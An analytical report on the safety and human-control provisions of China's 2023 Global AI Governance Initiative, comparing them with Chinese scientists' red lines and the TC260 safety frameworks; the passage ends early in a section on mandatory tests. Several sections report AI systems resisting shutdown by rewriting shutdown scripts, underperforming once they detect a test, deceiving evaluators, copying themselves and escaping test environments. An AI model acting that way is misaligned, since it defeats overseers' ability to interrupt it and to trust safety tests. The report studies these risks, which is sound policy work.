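# Safety and human control in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

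## What the initiative says about risk and where the wording came from

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) is the Chinese government's short statement of principles on artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. It has a brief preamble and eleven proposals, on subjects ranging from climate change to the AI supply chain. Most of the proposals concern who may develop AI and on what terms. One covers testing and human control, and another covers ethics review.

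The initiative is not binding. Its proposals follow the words "we would like to suggest the following", and the text has no signatories. With the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023), then China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the text to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked for its circulation as a General Assembly document. The UN issued it on 30 October as A/78/565. Because it is an annex to a letter and not a resolution, no state had to vote for it or accept any duty under it. The Chinese government submitted the same text again in November 2025, to a UN commission on science and technology, in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

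The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", meaning that a system does no harm, and "security", meaning protection against attack or threats to the state. A Chinese sentence about AI *anquan* can refer to either or both, so an English translator has to choose which word to use.

"Controllable" (可控) is similarly broad. Chinese policy documents often use it for a technical property of a system, alongside transparency and reliability. It is also part of the phrase 自主可控, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", which describes technology that a country can build and maintain without depending on foreign suppliers. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), an article on the ethical supervision of AI, was published under a journal theme with this phrase in its title. So an official who calls for controllable AI may mean that people can switch it off, that the government supervises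 it, or that it doesn't depend on foreign chips.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models, together with narrower systems that have dangerous abilities such as biological design. The term is common in Western and Chinese discussions of AI safety but does not appear in the initiative.

The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, differs from the English in several small ways. Where the English preamble has "We call on all countries", the Chinese has 我们重申, "we reiterate". The Chinese wording is more accurate, since officials and government advisers had already published most of the safety language, some of it word for word.

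### Human control

The initiative's best-known phrase, in its fifth proposal, is 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, officially translated as "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence places this duty on 研发主体 ("R&D entities"), the companies and laboratories that research and develop AI. It does not mention firms that only deploy AI, public bodies that buy it or people who use it.

According to the same sentence, R&D entities should also make AI more explainable (so that people can understand why a system produced an output) and more predictable, improve the accuracy of data, and build trustworthy technology that others can review, monitor and trace. Because these are all engineering qualities, human control reads most naturally as another property for developers to build in, and much less as a power that users or regulators hold over a finished system. The English is slightly firmer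 than the Chinese because it adds a "should" where the original has only a verb.

The phrase dates from September 2021, when the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, a government-appointed expert body, issued ethical norms for AI. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) gives the full text. Article 3 contains the same sixteen characters, but at the end of a list of entitlements. Humans keep full power to make their own decisions, and may choose whether to accept an AI service, withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and halt an AI system at any time.

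That list is the nearest thing to a definition of human control in any of the initiative's forerunners, and the drafters of 2023 left it out. Later disagreements over what "control" means have their root in this gap. The 2021 norms also applied to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, a much wider group than R&D entities. They were no stricter in practice: a note to the English translation, CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), points out that the norms contain neither a method of enforcement nor any punishments. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University. Its translators wrote that humans may "terminate" a system; the Chinese verb, 中止, is closer to "suspend".)

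The wording narrowed to R&D entities in November 2022, in the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), the initiative's closest precursor. Xinhua (2022), the state news agency, reported that China submitted the paper in Geneva to a meeting of states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper says governments "should require" R&D entities to discipline themselves, to "avoid premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences", and to keep AI always under human control. A year later, the initiative kept the references to R&D entities and human control but dropped the warning about premature use and the call for governments to impose these requirements. It names nobody to check that developers fulfil their duty.

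The four adjectives that end the sentence are older still, and come from the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), a set of eight principles for responsible AI. The fifth principle, "safe and controllable", lists them in the same order: 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (reviewable, open to supervision, traceable, trustworthy). Under the 2019 principles, AI systems were to acquire these qualities "gradually", but the initiative omits that word.

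The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had also applied the idea to weapons. Its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. The initiative calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI from all countries, especially major ones.

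The most vivid version came in Ambassador Zhang Jun's speech to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023. This was the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to the UN press release *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang said that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that countries should test and evaluate it over its whole life cycle, so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). The Chinese record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), contains the same stop-button image (摁下停止键). Zhang also wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously.

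Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* that Zhang's remarks on human control suggested "Chinese government awareness and concern about extreme AI risks", but it left open how willing Beijing was to act on them. That is a fair reading of the speech, but it is harder to read the initiative the same way. The initiative, released three months later, included the general formula but not the stop button or the risks beyond human control, which had given listeners some idea of what control was for. These details may have been left out only for brevity, since a speech has room for images that a list of principles does not.

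### Testing by level of risk

The fifth proposal opens with a sentence on testing, followed by one on human control. The official English text says that "we" should promote "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", practise agile governance, and carry out "tiered and category-based management" to respond quickly and effectively.

Agile governance means adjusting rules as the technology changes, without waiting for a complete law. Tiered and category-based management (分类分级管理) groups AI systems by type (分类) and ranks them by risk (分级), with stricter rules for higher-risk systems. Regulators using such a scheme could leave a photo filter nearly alone and examine a medical or military system closely.

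Agile governance and tiered, categorised regulation both predate the initiative. Agile governance is the last of the eight principles of 2019, where it means respecting the way AI develops while finding and resolving risks in good time. Tiered and categorised regulation appears in the 2021 paper on military AI, and the 2022 position paper joins the two ideas in a single phrase. The 2022 paper also calls on governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" and set up an early warning mechanism, but the initiative includes neither.

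Testing by level of risk is the newest idea in the three passages. The earlier documents call for assessment, but none ties it to levels of risk. The 2019 principles include a general capacity for assessing AI safety, the 2021 norms call for systematic monitoring and evaluation of risk, the 2022 paper calls for evaluating products before use, and Zhang's speech calls for testing over the life cycle.

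The Chinese for this new element, 风险等级测试评估体系, is more ambiguous than the English. It literally means "risk-level testing and assessment system". This could be a system in which the level of risk determines how much testing an AI product gets, as in the official translation, or equally one in which tests determine the level. On the first reading, someone must define the levels in advance, perhaps by sector or use, and a low-risk product may escape serious testing. On the second, developers or regulators would have to test a system before they knew its level. This suits general-purpose models better, because their dangerous abilities are hard to guess from their intended use. Neither version of the text settles which reading is meant. Countries are also only to "promote the establishment" of such a system (推动建立), which is less than establishing one.

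Chinese officials seem to have regarded testing as the main item. On the day of Xi's speech, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list includes testing based on risk levels, as the means of making AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable", but omits human control and ethics review.

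### Ethics first

The eighth proposal begins 坚持伦理先行, or "We should put ethics first" in the English version. It calls for AI principles, norms and accountability mechanisms, as well as ethical guidelines and a "sci-tech ethical review and regulatory system". It also calls on countries to clarify the responsibilities and powers of everyone involved with AI, protect the lawful interests of different groups, and respond promptly to ethical concerns at home and abroad.

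Under Chinese rules, ethics review means that committees approve certain research projects before they start and monitor them while they run, much as a hospital's ethics board does for trials on patients. The Chinese term, 科技伦理审查, refers to the ethics of science and technology as a whole, so the proposal would place AI inside a system that also covers fields such as medicine and biology. These committees review projects, and the proposal does not address whether they are well placed to judge a finished commercial model.

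Nearly all of this comes from the 2022 position paper. Its section on regulation has the same accountability mechanisms, "responsibilities and power boundaries", protection for all groups and prompt response to concerns at home and abroad, in almost the same order. The main change is again the grammatical subject. Each sentence in the 2022 paper began "Governments should", while the English initiative uses "we" and the Chinese version has no subject.

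The slogan "ethics first" has a domestic origin. Zhu and Chen, in *Building "AI for Good" Community with Shared Future*, connect it with the Chinese government's *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022), issued that March. Zhang Jun then made it the first of his five points at the Security Council. When Xi spoke in October 2023, China was recommending ethics review to other countries but had only just begun it at home. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's trial rules for ethics review committees, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), had come out ten days earlier.

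### Harms in the text, and what is missing

The initiative covers a fairly wide range of harms, scattered over several proposals:

- manipulation of public opinion, disinformation, and interference in other countries' internal affairs and social systems;
- misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime;
- careless development or use of AI by armed forces;
- theft, tampering, leaking and other illegal handling of personal information;
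- bias and discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender.

Only the item on terrorists and criminals comes close to what specialists call frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable systems. That item identifies who might misuse AI but doesn't specify what they might do with it. The initiative does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, and its only reference to biology is about protecting biodiversity.

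This is a little odd, because Zhang's letter asked for the document to be circulated under five items of the General Assembly's agenda, including one on the Biological Weapons Convention. Two others dealt with information technology in international security and with its criminal use. Someone at the Chinese mission evidently saw a connection, but the letter does not explain it, and the mission may simply have listed several items to put the text before more committees.

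The safety clauses lack most of what a regulator would need to apply them. They do not define human control or provide a test for whether a developer has kept it. They do not specify the number, names or contents of the risk tiers, or set thresholds of computing power or capability to separate them. No body is assigned to carry out testing, and although the last proposal supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework, it does not give that institution a testing role. There are no deadlines, and there is no mention of frontier models or of loss of control (失控), the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system.

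Declarations of principle typically lack definitions and deadlines, but that convention is a weaker explanation for the dangers the initiative leaves out, because earlier Chinese texts mentioned some of them. The last of the 2019 principles calls for continued research into the potential risks of "higher level of AI in the future", in the English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The initiative's first proposal keeps the second half of that sentence almost unchanged but omits the first half, about more advanced AI.

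So the drafters already had the vocabulary to describe these dangers, and a Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, had reminded them of the subject by warning of human extinction at the same Security Council meeting where Zhang spoke. It is unclear why they left these dangers out, and the wording fits two possible explanations. The text had an audience of developing countries, many of which cared more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it, and a vaguer text is easier to endorse. Or the Foreign Ministry may not have thought the subject important enough.

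### Huang's reading, and the question of "security"

Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote one of the more careful early readings of the initiative, *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, as a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Huang noted that Xi had spoken two weeks before the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, and identified access to AI, national sovereignty, and security as the initiative's three priorities.

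Huang was hopeful about the initiative's proposals for testing by level of risk, tiered management and action against terrorist misuse. They resembled what the United States, Britain and the European Union were proposing, and Huang thought such concrete suggestions gave democracies something to discuss with China without compromising on ethical questions. The column recommended concentrating on shared dangers, "such as taming risks from frontier models", as governments already did with China on climate and nuclear matters. The resemblance is real but limited. Western negotiators would have had to bring up frontier models themselves, and the initiative's respect for "differences in policies and practices among countries" lets each government define its own risk tiers.

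Huang expected conflict over access and sovereignty. The initiative's opposition to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" was aimed at American export controls on advanced chips, and its support for open-source AI and for the UN as a forum appealed to countries outside the leading group. The Chinese text supports this reading and is sharper than the English in places. It also requires companies that supply AI abroad to accept the jurisdiction of the receiving country's law (接受他国法律管辖), a clause that the translators omitted. The English opposes using AI technologies to manipulate opinion, while the Chinese opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) to do so, which points more directly at the leading power.

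The commitment to access is also in tension with the safety clauses. The fourth proposal encourages countries to make AI technology open-source, while the fifth has developers ensure that AI always remains under human control. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot halt the copies. It is hard to see how developers could do both without limits on what they release, and the initiative has no such limits.

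Huang also noted in the column that earlier Chinese statements in English had used "safety", whereas the initiative used "security", although both words translate *anquan*. Huang suggested that this move "away from both safety and ethics language" could mean China was turning to more pragmatic concerns.

The word "safety" does not appear in the initiative's English text, although most of its forerunners use "safety" or "safe". The English version of the 2019 principles has "Safety and Controllability", the 2022 position paper has "safe, reliable, controllable", and Zhang told the Security Council that "safety is the bottom line that must be upheld".

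However, this usage is weak evidence of a change in policy, because it was not new and did not last. The 2021 paper on military AI already had "security, reliability and manageability" in its English text. The initiative's preamble lists four qualities that AI should have, 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性, and the official English version has "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Shanghai Declaration, which came out of a conference in that city in July 2024, lists the same four Chinese nouns in the same order. Its English version, which the Chinese government included in its 2025 submission, has "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", and one of its sections is titled "Maintaining AI safety".

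Translation is a more likely explanation for the word "security". Both the initiative and the 2021 military paper open with the same diplomatic formula about "common, comprehensive, cooperative" and sustainable security. "Security" is the only possible translation there, and the translators probably kept using it through the rest of the text. The initiative also still uses ethics language, with a whole proposal on ethics, most of it copied from the 2022 paper.

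## How the initiative compares with Chinese scientists' warnings

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addressed the Security Council in July 2023 as an invited expert, not a Chinese delegate. Zeng warned that AI could cause human extinction in the near term because people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and in the long term because nobody has given a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, any practical reason to protect humans. Zeng also wanted humans to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI.

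Two months earlier, Zeng had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, also signed it. The statement describes no mechanism and proposes no policy, so it shows only that some senior Chinese researchers were willing to sign a warning about extinction.

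*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues, is much more detailed than the initiative. It came out on 24 October 2023, six days after Xi announced the initiative. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan were also co-authors. Xue is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

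Their argument starts with companies building systems that plan and act by themselves. Developers do not know how to give such a system exactly the goals they intend, and a malicious user could deliberately give it harmful ones. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to avoid correction. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world, until nobody could switch it off.

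The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It urged governments to register advanced models, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and obtain access to models before release to test for dangerous abilities. It also said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to pause it.

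### The International Dialogues and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of private meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. The first took place in Britain in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its participants repeated the one-third figure for both developers and government funding of academic and non-profit research. They also wrote that "sufficient human control needs to be ensured" for advanced systems, wording close to the initiative's. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Ya-Qin Zhang urged governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering".

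The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
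- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

Press coverage tended to shorten the list. For example, Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* mentions only bioweapons and cyberattacks, the two most familiar dangers. The other three red lines concern loss of control. The one on deception matters most for testing, because a system that can deceive its evaluators can pass any test they set.

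The red lines are inexact, because "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgement and the line on cyberattacks gives no figure for a serious loss. The signatories partly recognised this and asked for research into how to measure whether a system is approaching a line. They also wanted states to register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. According to a news report on the website Portside, the group's next meeting, in September 2024, proposed national AI safety authorities that would register systems and agree on red lines together, coordinated by an international body.

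In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai. Its statement, reproduced on the dialogues' web page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, makes a stronger factual claim than the group's earlier statements: some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories, including Yao and Hinton, wanted developers to provide safety assurances before deployment, including outside evaluations, and states to agree on red lines that others could verify. The statement's Chinese title calls for 人类控制 ("human control"), the same term the initiative uses, but it adds 对齐 (alignment, making a system's goals match what people intend) and applies both to advanced AI specifically.

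Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, also warned in 2025 about AI that improves itself. Such AI has since become less hypothetical. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither remark necessarily describes a breach of the first red line, which allows self-improvement that humans approve and assist. Establishing how much the humans were still doing would require an outside check.

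"Pacing the Frontier" is a statement by employees of American frontier companies, addressed to the US government. It is easy to mistake for part of this series because Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists it among the subjects of its brief of 23 September 2026. More than 1,200 people at companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it by the day after its release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the first day's list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories want the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they ask for neither a stop nor a pause.

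China's foreign ministry dismissed a related American proposal as "fearmongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September 2026 for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need Chinese cooperation. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. That objection is largely about who sets the terms, and we can't infer from it how officials would receive a similar plan from Yao or Xue.

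### Where the initiative and the scientists differ

| | The initiative | The scientists' statements, 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms | Disinformation, terrorist and criminal misuse, careless military use, privacy violations, bias | Extinction, mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, self-copying, power seeking, deception |
| Who must act | R&D entities for human control; elsewhere an unspecified "we" | Frontier developers, national regulators, public funders and an international body |
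| Thresholds | Risk levels without names or contents | Five red lines; registration above set levels of computing power or capability |
| Verification | Developers make their technology reviewable; nobody has the job of reviewing it | Government access and outside evaluation before deployment; red lines that states can verify |
| Funding | No figure | At least a third of AI research and development spending on safety |

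The initiative and the scientists' warnings agree in principle on the need for human control, testing before harm occurs and some form of international body. A government that adopted all the scientists' measures could say it was carrying out the initiative.

A government could follow the initiative without doing what the scientists ask. It could sort AI products into three tiers by sector, require an ethics form for each and report that it had done what the initiative suggests, while its companies trained systems that could deceive their testers. The most serious gap is in verification. The scientists assume that a developer may lose control of a system without realising it, so they want someone other than the developer to check.

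Cost explains part of the difference, since scientists can ask for a third of all research spending without having to find the money. But Chinese diplomats would have given up very little by endorsing the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, since China already belongs to the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

### Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia AI's reports are the fullest regular record of whether Chinese institutions have moved towards the scientists' concerns. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said in a talk that the reports cover policy, technical research, China's international positions, the views of experts and the public, and industry practice (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). The staff mostly collect and classify Chinese regulations, standards, papers and public statements, many of which have no English translation.

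The first edition, from October 2023, is about 160 pages long and already covers the initiative. Concordia found that China had powerful domestic tools, including an algorithm registry, security reviews and ethics reviews. Regulators were not yet using these tools against frontier risks but could adapt them to do so. At least thirteen notable laboratories had published safety research in the previous year. Their evaluations of language models did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and the tests companies disclosed mainly covered truthfulness and toxic content. Concordia judged that companies had taken a largely passive approach to frontier risks. It also found too little survey data to say much about public opinion.

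By May 2024, when the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* came out, technical research had moved closer to the subjects the scientists had warned about. Over the previous six months, Chinese researchers had produced nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety, and eleven groups accounted for a substantial portion of them. Topics included misuse in biology and chemistry, ways to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and tests for power seeking and self-awareness. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit and issued a joint statement on AI governance with France.

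The 2025 edition recorded faster growth. That August, Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, wrote in *Time* that the number of Chinese frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year, and that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years.

Concordia released the fourth edition on 14 July 2026, with an interactive website. Its count rose from around 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had co-authored about one paper in ten.

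The rise from 15 papers a month to 57 in two years is large, but the first figure is a six-month average and the second is for a single month. The count also does not measure quality or funding. The scientists had asked for a share of spending to go to safety, but nobody appears to have published a figure for what China spends on AI safety. In a ChinaTalk essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". If that is right, the growth has come almost entirely from established institutions, whose researchers depend on the state for funding and may be slow to criticise its policies.

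Concordia also takes part in the field it describes. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks jointly with Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the papers it counts now include a partner's. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the speakers in 2026 included Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director. It also tests models itself, as *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes. Concordia needs good relations with these institutions and has an interest in showing foreigners that Chinese safety work is worth engaging with. That is a reason to check its interpretations, but less of a reason to doubt its facts, since most of its sources are public. It also publishes unwelcome findings, including the one that follows.

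### The case for ranking loss of control lower

A major state-affiliated think tank published a comprehensive report on AI safety in late 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) could escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank appears to be the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under the industry ministry. Ding translated the key takeaways of CAICT's 2025 report in *ChinAI #343*.

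This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because regulators have limited staff, and fraud, data leaks and faked videos already harm people every day. Like many Western officials, the think tank ranked misuse above loss of control, but it did not dismiss frontier risk in general. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Its disagreement with the scientists is about how much warning there will be. If systems that are hard to control cause small accidents first, regulators can wait for those accidents before raising the priority of control. But the red line on deception concerns a system that behaves well until it can no longer be corrected. Regulators would then have to prepare while the danger still looked unlikely, and a ranking based on near-term likelihood would place it too low at that stage.

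*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped test environments and breached other systems. A wait-and-see policy relies on visible accidents like these, but they also make it harder than in 2025 to defend the claim that loss of control is "unlikely in the near term". The CAC, China's lead AI regulator, included loss of control in its latest safety framework in September 2026.

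### Do the scientists influence policy?

Yao, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed these statements as individuals, and no ministry has to act on them. The statements also don't show how many of their colleagues disagree or have no opinion, because organisers of safety dialogues invite people who already worry about catastrophe, and foreign readers looking for Chinese warnings find only the scientists who give them. The government can gain goodwill abroad by letting respected academics speak about extinction, without changing any rules.

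Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that authority over AI lies mostly with security and information agencies, which want control over data and public opinion, and with economic ministries, which want fast adoption. Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen warned that a fabricated video of a senior leader could cause unrest. In Lee's view, the frontier-risk community has far less institutional power, and Xi's call for human control does not specify whose control he means. Lee writes for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry with China, but observers with other perspectives have reached similar conclusions. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*,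 found regulators still more focused on content than on catastrophic risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

Several of the scientists, however, hold positions from which they can influence policy. Xue Lan, who co-wrote *Managing AI Risks*, chaired the committee that wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms, and Zeng was a member. The initiative's wording on human control came from this committee. Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, at its study session on AI in April 2025. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue with Zeng on superintelligence. After the Shanghai dialogue, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials.

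The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest institutional result. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of scientists who took up AI safety in the late 2010s. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who give it access to officials and foreign scientists.

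AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, casts doubt on how much influence the association has, despite its access. In July 2025 Chinese companies renewed a set of safety commitments under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, did not join the second round. None of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, although compliance was patchy in other countries too.

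Zhou Bowen's post on a standards committee may matter more. Zhou chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute, a state centre for testing information security, and CAICT, the apparent source of the medium-to-low ranking. Zhou can put frontier risks on the agenda, but will need the agreement of colleagues whose employers have other priorities.

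The scientists' warnings have been taken up more widely than the measures they proposed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Managing AI Risks* had made a similar argument three years earlier. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slower development.

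## How risk-based testing and ethics review were put into practice

Risk-based testing requires defined risk levels, which the initiative does not contain. TC260 set out to write them in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which it issued on 9 September 2024 expressly to implement the initiative. It has published a new version every September since. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the initiative as the reason for the first two versions, but attributes the third to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it.

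All three are guidance rather than law, so a company commits no offence by ignoring them. They still indicate official thinking, because the CAC guided the drafting of the latest one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy, using a committee with more technical expertise.

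### Three versions of the framework

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk categories | Flaws in the technology itself; harms from its use | Adds knock-on effects on society | Same three, with separate sections on agents, robots and cyberattacks |
| Grading | By features, functions and setting, with no named levels | By setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, in five levels | Same three criteria |
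| Loss of control | A future possibility, listed under ethics | Also part of a guiding principle | A guiding principle, and a kind of behaviour already seen in tests |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Version 1.0 repeated the initiative's phrase about a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, but didn't define the levels. TC260 went further than the initiative by suggesting that AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity be registered, as the scientists had, though it gave no figure. It also warned of dangers that the initiative omits. It wrote that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could automate cyberattacks, and that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called this a "substantial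 treatment of frontier AI risks".

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework introduced the grading principles, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The principles partly clarify what the initiative meant by testing based on risk levels. Setting and scale describe how people use a system, so an official can largely assign a level before anyone tests it. Only the level of intelligence requires someone to find out what the model can do. This works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but less well for a general-purpose model that anyone can download, since nobody knows in advance where people will use it or how many will.

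Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes the concern more concrete, describing models that refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. TC260 concluded that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid, the same worry behind the scientists' red line on deception.

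The cyber section of 3.0 warns that AI lets unskilled attackers run complex operations by typing instructions, that defences built on fixed rules can't keep up, and that an agent given a legitimate task may attack a system without being told to because doing so helps complete the task. In the preface, TC260 added that AI is starting to improve itself recursively, and called for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

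The initiative's wording on human control appears verbatim in the fifth principle of 3.0, at the end of a sentence about building laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. This makes control a job for the state as well as for R&D entities, and restores something from the 2022 position paper that the initiative had dropped. But 3.0 is voluntary, so the principle doesn't give any agency the power to exercise that control.

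The CAC does have such powers, so its statements are worth following. Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 came out, that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

### The tests that companies must pass

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

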